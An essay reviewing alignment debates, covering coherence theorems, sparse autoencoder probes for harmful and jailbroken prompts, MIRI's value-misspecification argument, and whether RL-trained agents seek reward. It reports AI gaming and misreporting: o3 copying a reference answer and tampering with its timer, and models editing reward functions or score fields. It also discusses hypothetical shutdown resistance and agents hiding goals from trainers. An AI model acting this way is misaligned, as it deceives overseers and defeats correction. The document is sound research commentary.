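The inflation of the 1970s exposed the mistake of treating the Phillips curve as a set of stable trade-offs between inflation and unemployment from which policymakers could choose. In AI alignment, critics found fault with two influential ideas without a comparable change in the AI systems. They challenged the logic of the coherence argument, which concerns how any highly capable agent must choose. They also tested sparse autoencoders, a method for finding concepts inside a neural network, against simpler methods on the same network, and the simpler methods performed better.

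### The coherence argument

An agent *maximizes expected utility* if it assigns a number, called a utility, to every outcome and always picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by each outcome's probability. For about fifteen years, many alignment researchers argued that any sufficiently advanced AI system would behave as if it did this, because an agent that didn't could be exploited.

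Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. It starts with cocoa and pays a cent to swap it for coffee, another cent to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for cocoa. It now has the drink it started with and three cents less. Philosophers call this a *money pump*, and a clever agent would presumably stop making choices that allowed it.

The *coherence argument* extends this reasoning from circular preferences to every departure from expected-utility maximization. Its first premise is that there are theorems proving that any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow a *dominated* strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The second premise is that advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies. If both premises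 are true, advanced agents will look like expected-utility maximizers. Researchers often inferred from this that such agents would seek power and resist being shut down.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejected the first premise in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He went through the theorems that alignment researchers had cited and found that none of them has this content. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

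- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- *Continuity*: roughly, no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.

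The theorem does not cover what happens to an agent that violates these axioms. Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness can fail, though it can seem obvious because an agent offered two things has to choose something. Thornley's counterexample is a person with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone indifferent between them would prefer the egg once a dollar was added to it. If this person still has no preference, they have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*.

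There is a money pump for such people too, which Thornley takes from the philosophers Ruth Chang and Johan Gustafsson. A person who has the egg and a dollar trades both for the album, since they don't prefer what they have. They then trade the album for the egg alone, for the same reason, and end up with the same egg and one dollar less.

But the agent with circular preferences wanted to make every trade, whereas this person could have refused either trade without acting against any preference. Thornley proposes a rule for such agents: never choose an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, the person who gave up the egg and the dollar keeps the album. Thornley shows that the rule blocks every money pump of this kind. It also never requires agents to act against their preferences, provided their strict preferences are transitive and they know which trades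 are coming and can plan ahead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) credits a philosopher named Petersen with formalizing the reply, and concludes that coherence arguments are weaker than alignment researchers have often assumed.

### What the defenders replied

Some defenders thought that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. In a looser sense, the term covers any proof that an agent must be consistent in some way to avoid some kind of waste. A critic gave a small example in a comment on the post. If an agent can name the price it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and no round trip ever extracts money from it, then its preferences cannot be circular. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but it falls well short of showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. It also assumes completeness, as the critic pointed out, because the agent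 has to name a price for every move.

The same critic argued that a plain-English summary of a theorem needn't list every assumption. That is reasonable for assumptions nobody would dispute, but the conclusion here depends on completeness. Gustafsson's 2022 book offers money pumps for all four axioms, and those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. *Absolutist AI* (2023) also notes that the other arguments of this type need it. An agent with preferential gaps therefore avoids all these money pumps, unless someone finds a better one.

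Another commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that critics need a more compelling case against completeness, and against other ways of showing that such agents can be exploited. But the burden of proof is on defenders, since the coherence argument was supposed to rest on existing proofs. Defenders have since looked for more modest results. For example, johnswentworth (2024) tried to show in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* that coherence has nontrivial implications in at least one simple kind of environment.

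Thornley and his main critic ended up agreeing on most of the substance. The critic had never thought that coherence theorems alone could show that AI poses a danger, and held that one must also argue that AI systems will have goals. There may be good arguments for that, and a bad argument for a conclusion doesn't make the conclusion false. Advanced systems might also develop complete preferences for reasons unrelated to exploitation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes developers for generally collecting preference data by making people choose between two alternatives, without letting them say that the two are incomparable. A system trained on such data might learn to rank every pair of options.

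Thornley published the objection in February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, so some researchers may have lost interest in the coherence argument partly because AI systems had changed, and the new language models did not look much like maximizers. But the objection does not depend on any fact about language models. Anyone who looked up the theorems could have made it in 2007, when the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published what seems to be the first version of the coherence argument.

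### How sparse autoencoders work

Sparse autoencoders raise the more practical question of how to tell what a network is representing. When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an *activation*. A single number usually responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this happens because the network represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list. Each concept corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern across the whole list, and an activation is the sum of the few patterns relevant at that moment.

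A *sparse autoencoder (SAE)* is a small second network that tries to recover those patterns. It approximates an activation x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is a direction that the SAE has learned, called a *feature*, and each z measures how strongly that feature is present. (The full version adds a constant term.) Training minimizes the error of the approximation plus a penalty that grows with the z values, which pushes most of them to zero. In one typical setup, an activation of 2,304 numbers feeds an SAE with 73,728 features, of which perhaps a hundred or so are active at a time.

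Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts an SAE should find. They, or another language model, label each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that responds to mentions of the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish. In 2024 Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its chatbot, so the chatbot mentioned the bridge in every answer.

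Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. Its retrospective, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes the hope that SAEs might make any activation readable. If SAEs had found the network's true concepts, researchers could have looked for deception, for example, by checking whether the relevant features were active.

### The test on harmful requests

Without a list of a network's true concepts, nobody could check directly whether SAEs had found them, so the DeepMind team tested SAEs on a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to use SAEs to detect harmful user requests, even those containing a *jailbreak*, wording meant to trick the model into complying.

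They ran prompts through Gemma 2 9B, an openly available Google model, and trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, on its activations. The training set had 4,046 prompts, including harmful requests with jailbreaks added and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. Another 3,850 prompts came from different sources and used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

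Smith and Rajamanoharan's team compared two kinds of probe. An ordinary *linear probe* multiplies every number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The SAE probes could use only one or a few features. The team expected the SAE probes to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to learn quirks of the training data.

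Instead, the linear probe generalized better than the SAE probes. The standard score for such probes is the chance that they rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Those using about 20 features fit it well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

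The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's approximation of each activation instead of the activation itself. On unfamiliar prompts this lowered the score by 0.048, so the probe would misrank about one pair in twenty instead of one in a thousand. The SAE had lost information about harmful intent that the original activations contained.

Smith and colleagues deprioritized fundamental work on SAEs and suggested that the field had over-invested in them, but they did not call SAEs useless. By inspecting SAE features, they had noticed that only their harmless examples contained questions, a quirk any probe could have exploited. They fixed the data before the comparison, so the SAEs had probably helped the linear probe win. They also became unsure whether even a perfect SAE should have won, since "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses.

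### What later work confirmed and recovered

A single task might have been a poor test. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a parallel study, tested whether adding SAE probes would help a researcher who already had the usual methods. It used 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. With plentiful data, the selection procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs didn't help on average when data were scarce or unbalanced either. The study isn't fully independent, because two of its five authors also worked on the DeepMind results, but it checked the core findings on a second model, Llama 3.1.

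SAEs also did poorly at *steering*, which means changing a model's output by adjusting its activations. On the benchmark *AxBench* (2025), prompting the model to mention a concept worked better than turning up the matching feature. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and set the steering strength separately for each feature. This improved SAE steering to almost the level of a standard fine-tuning method, though prompting still worked better. So part of the earlier failure came from bad labels. However, this procedure needs labelled examples, and SAEs had been attractive partly because they didn't need them.

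The most damaging evidence comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). It tested four SAE designs on artificial activations made by adding together a few of 3,200 known directions, so that the superposition hypothesis was true by construction. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Yet all four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, which researchers might have taken as a sign of success.

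On real models, Korznikov's team compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 when used as probes. Keeping parts only *near* their random values makes the test less severe, because a direction can stay within the permitted range and still turn a good way towards a real concept. The test on artificial data doesn't have that weakness, and the SAEs failed it too.

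SAEs have done better when researchers don't know what they are looking for. Peng and colleagues point out that the failures involve concepts chosen in advance, while the successes involve discovering concepts, such as what makes people click on a headline. The DeepMind team came to the same view, and in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* Nanda calls SAEs "pretty great" for generating hypotheses about a puzzling system. Researchers have not abandoned SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of SAEs in language processing and concludes that a feature can be useful for controlling a model even when the explanation attached to it is wrong.

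### Why these are cases of error

Unlike the steam locomotive manual, the coherence argument fails even for the agents it was meant to describe. Its proponents applied it to every sufficiently advanced agent, including agents like Thornley's, which follows a rule and has preferential gaps. The weaker claim, that such agents will avoid circular preferences, was better supported than the original in both 2007 and 2023. The SAE probes and the linear probe used activations from the same layer of the same model on the same prompts, so a change in AI systems cannot explain why one did better.

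The evidence of error is stronger for the coherence argument, because a single counterexample refutes a claim about all agents. By contrast, a team can drop a method just because another does the job with fewer resources, even if everything the team believed about the method was true. Fashion also influences which methods researchers drop. agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, calls the reaction against sparse autoencoders an overcorrection, and the Stanford blog post *Methodological disaster zone* suggests that interpretability researchers agonize over their methods more than anyone else in AI. The DeepMind team's wider move away from reverse-engineering networks was also partly a response to changes in AI systems. In late 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* listed long chains of reasoning and agentic behaviour among the things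 existing techniques struggled with.

The claims involved in the SAE case therefore fared differently. The DeepMind team predicted that SAE probes would cope better with unfamiliar prompts, and this was false of the model they tested. The belief that SAEs recover a network's true concepts looks doubtful after Korznikov's experiments. The superposition hypothesis, which inspired the method, may still be right, because those experiments assumed it was true, so the SAEs' failure in them isn't evidence against it. An estimate of how often alignment theories are false should count the failed prediction as an error, but not the superposition hypothesis, even though interest in both fell at the same time.

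## Was the literal-minded maximizer wrong, or about another kind of system?

According to the coherence argument, an advanced AI system would act as if it were maximizing something. Researchers who accepted this also worried that people would give such a system its goal as a formula, that the formula would leave out most of what people care about, and that the system would pursue it to the letter. Then language models arrived, and they mostly did what their users meant. Some researchers took this as evidence that the worry had been mistaken, while others answered that it had never been about systems of that kind.

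### The broom and the cauldron

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for longer than almost anyone, explained the worry with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. In a 2016 talk, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Eliezer Yudkowsky supposed that Mickey had written the broom's goal as a formula:

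U = 1 if the cauldron is full, and 0 if it is empty.

One difficulty is that the formula leaves out the other things Mickey cares about. On Yudkowsky's rough scale, a flooded workshop subtracts 10 points, a death subtracts at least 1,000, and a funny outcome adds 0.2, and the list goes on indefinitely. The other difficulty is that the broom can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure, and one more bucket would make it 99.95 per cent sure. The formula gives that bucket an expected gain of 0.0005 points and no penalty, so the broom fetches it. If the bucket also brings a 1 per cent chance of a flood, the expected loss on Mickey's scale is 0.1 points, two hundred times the gain.

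The obvious fixes cause new problems. Soares (2017) pointed out in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* that a broom that understood its surroundings well enough would try to stop Mickey from switching it off, because being switched off would make a full cauldron less likely. Yudkowsky considered penalizing every side effect, but a robot that had to cure cancer while changing as little else as possible might then make sure that the patient died anyway, to keep the death statistics the same.

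Soares, then MIRI's executive director, concluded that human values were too complicated to write down and that AI systems would have to learn them. He didn't think learning them would be enough. Natural selection shaped human brains only for passing on genes, yet people use birth control. An AI system might likewise learn a goal that matched its designers' objective during training but diverged from it later. So by 2017 MIRI was describing two dangers. People might specify the wrong goal, and even if they specified the right one, the system might pursue something else.

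### What GPT-4 was evidence against

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had common sense, gave reasonable answers to moral questions, and, unlike the literal-minded maximizer, usually did what people intended even when they worded a request badly. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore think alignment is somewhat easier than they had thought before.

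Matthew Barnett distinguished between understanding human values, specifying them and caring about them. An AI system that understands them might still lie about them or say nothing. Specifying them requires a function that people can consult to find out how good any outcome is. A system that cares about them acts to promote them. Barnett accepted that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them. His argument was about specification, which MIRI had called the value identification problem and had repeatedly described as hard. He thought that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and that anyone could consult it.

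Barnett supported this reading with one of Yudkowsky's parables. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and a genie grants the wish by throwing the mother out of the building. Yudkowsky explained that the wish had left out many judgements that the wisher's brain would make. Barnett argued that if those were the missing judgements, a system with ordinary human judgement would supply them, and MIRI couldn't now demand something much better.

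Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people would approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting those values into the system's goals. Barnett answered, correctly, that he had never said otherwise. Another commenter restated Barnett's point more usefully, saying that a programmer could now refer to human values with a line of code that asks GPT what is good. A critic objected that a line of code could also telephone a random stranger and ask, and nobody thinks that solves part of alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, because a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision. But the critic was right that a source of good answers doesn't make a powerful system act on them.

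A commenter who defended MIRI explained why it might be harder for a system to learn to want the right things than to know what they are. Reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs. A system that reasons badly about chemistry will probably reason badly about economics too, so training that rewards success tends to correct it, but a system with the wrong goals can still predict both perfectly well. Someone objected that trainers can penalize bad behaviour in as many examples as they like. The defender replied with the example of a system that wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes it will get to do so only if it first makes the diamonds its trainers ask for. During training it behaves exactly like a system that wants diamonds, so the penalties don't change its real goal.

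GPT-4 doesn't undermine MIRI's claim that human values are too complicated to write down, because nobody wrote them down. GPT-4 learned them from text and from people's ratings, much as Soares had said an AI system would have to. It does count against MIRI's claim that a usable specification of those values would be hard to get, at least if ordinary human judgement is good enough to serve as one. Soares doubts that it is, because a specification that works for everyday dilemmas may fail when a far more powerful system optimizes for it. GPT-4's good behaviour is also some evidence that training can shape what a system does as well as what it knows, but it is weak evidence about a system clever enough to hide its goals.

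MIRI's researchers were plainly wrong about the order in which AI would acquire its abilities. Rob Bensinger of MIRI admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general. Barnett suspected that this expectation was why specification had looked so hard. If machines learned to understand English only just before they became superintelligent, there would be no time to use that understanding for alignment. Because the mistake was about the order of abilities, it can't be excused as a claim about some other kind of system.

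### Ruthenis's defence

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment on the forum LessWrong, went further in 2023, arguing that current AI systems provide nearly no data relevant to aligning *artificial general intelligence (AGI)*. By AGI he meant systems that can understand the world and act on it as flexibly as people do. The old arguments generalize from humans, the only such systems anyone has seen. Humans make long-term plans, deceive one another, and fight over small differences in values. The new evidence comes from the systems that current training methods happen to produce. People call both kinds of system AI, but they also use the term for the computer-controlled opponents in an old shooting game, and nobody would study those to learn how language models work.

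Ruthenis accepted the evidence that language models did not secretly plan and scheme. He thought it showed that they weren't AGI, but not whether AGI would be safe. In his view, one missing ability both made them harmless and limited what they could achieve. He expected that models a thousand times larger, trained with the existing methods, would still be safe but would never do anything really interesting, such as inventing whole scientific fields by themselves. He also expected engineers to remove this limit eventually, and the safety with it, perhaps through a small change whose importance nobody noticed.

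Ryan Greenblatt, now chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, raised two objections in the comments. The first was that AI systems no smarter than people could still transform the world, for instance by doing all of humanity's research faster and more cheaply. The second was that language-model agents might do this while being unable to plan anything complicated in a single *forward pass*, one run of the network, which produces the next word or part of a word. They would have to plan in written text, which people could read. Greenblatt gave this about a 15 per cent chance. Ruthenis answered that a system could not automate all research without reasoning about how to reach its goals. Greenblatt agreed, since his point was only about where that reasoning would happen.

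Greenblatt would have accepted the weaker claim that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is not much evidence about far more powerful systems. He thought "nearly no data" went too far, because researchers could still learn a good deal from careful experiments on current models. Ruthenis conceded that his wording might have been too strong, but restated his main point that nobody has much evidence that AGI will share the limitations of today's models.

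A commenter who had helped develop shard theory, a rival account of how training gives a system its motives, objected to the comparison with humans. Humans also tend to care about one another and have not destroyed the world, so one could draw the opposite conclusion from them. To choose between the two conclusions, Ruthenis would need to identify a mechanism that humans and future AI systems share. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because without such a mechanism the old theory rests on an analogy that its defenders can adjust as they like.

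Another commenter tried to quantify the evidence. Suppose people who feared an alien invasion caught an animal from the aliens' planet and found that it would happily summarize novels and follow instructions. Ruthenis compared this to a tribe that adopts a friendly puppy from a nearby industrial civilization and concludes that the civilization won't take its land. The commenter replied that language models are much more capable than puppies. Their good behaviour might favour the hypothesis that AI can greatly speed up science without dangerous goal-seeking by a ratio of 1.5 or 2 to 1. Someone who began at 50 per cent would then move to between 60 and 67 per cent, which is a modest change but larger than "nearly no data" allows.

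### The forecast and the mathematics of 2026

Ruthenis held that language models were safe for the same reason that they were limited, so his forecast about discoveries tests his defence. In February 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) described a new result in particle physics. Physicists had long assumed that a class of quantities describing collisions between gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, were zero in the simplest calculations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 conjectured a formula for a special case in which they are not zero, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. The next month, the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced in a note, which Willison (2026) quotes, that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. Knuth called this a dramatic advance in "creative problem solving".

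The results then came faster. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check of earlier forecasts, counts more than a dozen open questions that AI agents had settled with proofs or counterexamples, all verified by formal proof checkers. In August, as Willison reported, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Nobody had made progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade, and each solution cost less than $2,000 in computing at list prices. OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success.

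These results are interesting by any ordinary standard, so the broad version of Ruthenis's forecast was wrong. The narrower version, about inventing whole fields, is harder to judge, because even a long list of solved problems is not by itself a new field. When an AI system proves a conjecture, people have usually already stated the problem and decided that it matters. The gluon formula goes a little further because the model also proposed the statement, but it did so in an established field and alongside physicists.

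Ruthenis had changed his forecast before any of this happened. In *A Bear Case*, from March 2025, he expected that letting models reason at much greater length would not lead to mathematics "being solved", and added that if it did, his other predictions might be invalid. By early October, in *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, he thought that language models could "basically automate formal math without becoming AGIs". He reasoned that people need new concepts to get through a long proof because they can keep only about seven ideas in mind at once, while a language model can hold far more and recall obscure tricks from the whole literature. He still gave an 80 per cent probability to a scenario in which language models never become generally intelligent and cannot even automate research on language models.

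Ruthenis deserves credit for revising his view before the 2026 proofs appeared. But the revision also protected his theory from them. Success in mathematics would have counted heavily against the theory in March, but hardly at all by October. One commenter on *A Bear Case* had already complained that Ruthenis would change his mind only once language models were practically AGI. Another replied that people understand intelligence too poorly to name good intermediate tests. If that is true, outsiders have little way to check the theory before it matters.

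A defender could say instead that the systems of 2026 are not the ones Ruthenis described in 2023. His forecast assumed that developers kept the existing training methods, and they have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) compares this later training to AlphaZero's and suggests that it may make models more like the alien optimizers of the older arguments. Ruthenis had warned from the start that a small change might produce a different kind of system, so this reply isn't simply an excuse made up afterwards. But he did not say how much reinforcement learning a model could undergo and still count as a language model.

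The reply has two problems. First, in March 2025 Ruthenis discussed reinforcement learning on language models at length and treated it as part of the same limited approach. Second, he had held that the same limit applied to both ability and danger. If the new training removed that limit, the agents of 2026 belong to the class that the old arguments describe, and their behaviour is direct evidence about those arguments. A defender therefore can't consistently exempt these agents from the forecast about discoveries and also dismiss them as evidence about AGI.

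### Where researchers now draw the line

Early in 2026, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that several researchers had become much more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He thinks pretraining gives models a fairly good understanding of human values, and that developers can fail many times and learn from it. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Jan Leike of Anthropic was more cautious, saying that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models weren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt likewise expected many methods to fail once models became far more capable than people.

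Soares treats success at mathematics as a sign that the dangerous kind of system is close, while Ruthenis had come to think that such success was possible without it. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports a talk Soares gave at Harvard that March, in which he imagined mad scientists breeding highly intelligent razor crabs to run factories and weapons. He said people should get worried before the crabs start winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as language models already had.

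Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, has drawn the line more usefully. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" and remains very worried about later ones. At the start of 2024 he had listed three ways in which training might produce a dangerously misaligned system, and given each a probability of becoming a catastrophic problem:

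- Pretraining alone might do it (5–10 per cent).
- Reinforcement learning might bring out a malicious character that the model had learned to imitate (10–15 per cent).
- A large amount of reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world might create an agent that seeks power for its own ends (20–25 per cent).

By late 2025, developers had greatly scaled up pretraining without producing such a system, and Hubinger lowered the first figure to 1–5 per cent. He thought the third danger had not yet had a chance to appear, because developers did little training on tasks such as running a business for months. He was also claiming that present systems are the wrong kind to test the worry. But he had named the relevant kind of training two years earlier, and outsiders can in principle check whether a company has started doing it, which is a much more specific test than whether a system is "not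 yet AGI".

### Why the case is hard to sort

In the 2016 talk, Yudkowsky described the agent filling the cauldron as "arbitrarily advanced", and said that it might be "only slightly advanced" or "extremely advanced". That seems to include fairly modest systems. But he also gave the agent a utility function, a formula for what to maximize, and GPT-4 has no such formula. GPT-4 is a counterexample, or at least an awkward case, if his argument was about any system that advanced, but it is irrelevant if the argument was only about systems with a utility function. Nobody had to choose between these readings in 2016, because no system existed that could fill a cauldron sensibly without such a formula.

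Soares's 2017 talk is just as ambiguous, and both sides can quote it accurately. He said the serious question was how to make sure "the objectives we've specified are correct", which supports Barnett. Later he said the most important part of alignment was checking whether the goals inside a trained system matched the ones its designers had chosen, which supports MIRI.

Another commenter on Barnett's post put the critics' case to MIRI's defender, saying that developers were already training AI systems to do small, low-impact tasks, which the theory seemed to rule out. The commenter guessed the defender would reply that such training would fail once systems made plans too complicated for people to supervise. That may well be true, but the broom in the story only carried water, which anyone could have supervised. The reply would therefore protect the theory only by limiting it to more powerful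 systems than its best-known example required.

The cauldron argument still looks sound as an account of what would happen if someone built a powerful maximizer and gave it a crude formula. Developers went on to build something else, so to that extent the argument was replaced because the systems changed. But MIRI used the example to explain why it would be hard to align the AI that people would actually build, and it was wrong as a forecast of how people would give AI systems their goals. These conclusions don't settle whether a heavily trained agent will end up pursuing a goal its designers did not intend. MIRI had raised that possibility by 2017, and GPT-4's good behavior could not rule it out.

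## Do trained agents seek reward? How the answer changed with the systems

Hubinger worried most that a large amount of reinforcement learning might give an agent goals of its own. An older, more specific version of this worry was that the agent would want reward itself. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that this older version was mistaken. In 2025 he withdrew one of his supporting arguments because it did not fit language models.

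### Turner's case against reward as a goal

A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", which is easily read as saying that the trained agent seeks reward. That is true of one theoretical agent, AIXI, a mathematical idealization that no computer could run. AIXI considers every course of action and takes the one with the most expected reward. If it could seize the device that delivers its reward, it would do so and get rid of anyone who might interfere. Seizing one's own reward supply is called *wireheading*.

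Turner had believed that RL agents maximize reward even while writing a PhD on the theory of RL. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he changed his mind by looking at what training does with the reward. In the policy-gradient methods that the essay covers, each update has roughly this form:

change to the network = step size × advantage × (direction that makes the chosen action more likely)

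The *advantage* is how much better or worse the outcome was than expected, so reward helps determine the size and sign of the change. But the network doesn't have to receive the reward as an input, and nothing in the formula makes reward the network's goal.

Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is responding to the sight of rubbish, so training strengthens the link between seeing rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out that the button changes its behaviour, it still has no reason to press it, because it has never been rewarded for trying to get the button pressed. Turner first described this as reward reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he corrected his essay because that is not true in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain situations.

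Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argued that this doesn't mean they will want reward. He pointed out, as Soares had when discussing birth control, that evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making that their goal. Selection also can't separate things that always occur together. If the robot earns reward only at the bin, and the bin is the only red object in the room, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching bins and for reaching red things.

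Some theorems guarantee that an RL algorithm will find the behaviour with the most reward, but they assume that the agent explores everything. A person who learned that way would inevitably try addictive drugs and become addicted, even if there were none nearby. Real agents don't explore so thoroughly, partly because some actions are destructive. A robot that tried every action once would soon wreck itself.

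Turner's remaining argument was that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent thought about reward early in training, before other goals took hold. An agent trained from scratch knows nothing about reward at that stage. If it cleans a blue room, it has no more reason to start out thinking "putting rubbish away leads to reward" than "putting rubbish away leads to blue walls". By the time it is clever enough to understand the button, it already cares about tidy floors. It can also foresee that pressing the button would make it stop caring about tidying, so it leaves the button alone. Turner expected such agents to value reward a little, as many people do, but not above everything else.

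According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. This limit excludes some of the best-known RL agents of the 2010s. DeepMind's Atari player estimated the future score for each joystick move and picked the move with the highest estimate, and AlphaZero searched for moves that led to a predicted win. Both pursued reward fairly literally, but only through moves in a game, and neither represented a score counter that it might tamper with.

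### What pretraining changed

By 2025 language models were cheating on their tasks so often that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. In December 2025 he replied that they were confusing two kinds of behaviour. One is specification gaming, as when a model writes the expected answers straight into its code so that the tests pass. The other is reward optimization, in which a model tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the function that computes it. Turner thought that nearly everything observed so far was specification gaming, and that his essay had never been about that.

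The gaming had changed, though. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* points out that older RL systems usually found their tricks by accident, while newer models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then cheat on purpose. The evaluation organization METR asked OpenAI's o3 to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip. In one attempt, o3 copied the answer from the reference solution, labelled this in a comment as a "cheating route", and later tampered with the timer that determined its score. The timer case is hard to classify under Turner's distinction, because o3 falsified an input to the scoring rule without changing the rule itself, but could have given itself any score this way.

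Turner cited, as evidence on tampering, an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step to modify its own reward function. By his figures, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This supports his prediction that RL-trained systems won't primarily pursue the reward signal, but it shows only that tampering seldom arises as a by-product of training on other things. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models can learn to manipulate a score field when they have access to it during training and changing it earns reward.

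Turner kept his core claims that reward is not by definition the agent's goal and that reward functions don't normally represent goals. He withdrew the argument from timing because a language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and reward-seeking machines before its reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore think about reward on its first task, and training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner admitted that he hadn't understood this in 2022, when he was most comfortable picturing a robot trained from scratch by someone pressing a reward button. He now considered reward optimization more likely than before, partly because a model might also imitate the reward-seeking AI systems in its training text. Persona accounts develop this possibility.

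Later work puts the point about timing into a formula. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the gain in a behaviour's log-weight, a measure of how strongly the model leans towards it, over one batch of training:

gain = c × π × A

Here π is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, A is its average advantage, and c is a constant of the training recipe. If thoughts about the grader appear in 10 per cent of attempts, training increases their frequency a hundred times as fast as that of equally useful thoughts that appear in 0.1 per cent. If they never appear, training can't reinforce them, however useful they would have been. Unlike the language model, the robot starts with π at or near zero for such thoughts.

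*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirms the zero case in a simulation, where a trait could not spread if no action displayed it, even if the trait was correlated with reward. But the simulated policy was just a table of actions. In a neural network, strengthening one behaviour can alter others, so a trait might still appear as a side effect. So the argument from timing was never quite a proof, even for robots.

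### Teaching a model what its grader likes

Turner had also complained that nobody could reliably test why a model acted a certain way. A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle which kind it is, because "to get a higher reward" may be loose wording for "to do well".

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2026) introduced a test for reward-seeking, which it defined as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers changed those beliefs and looked for changes in behaviour.

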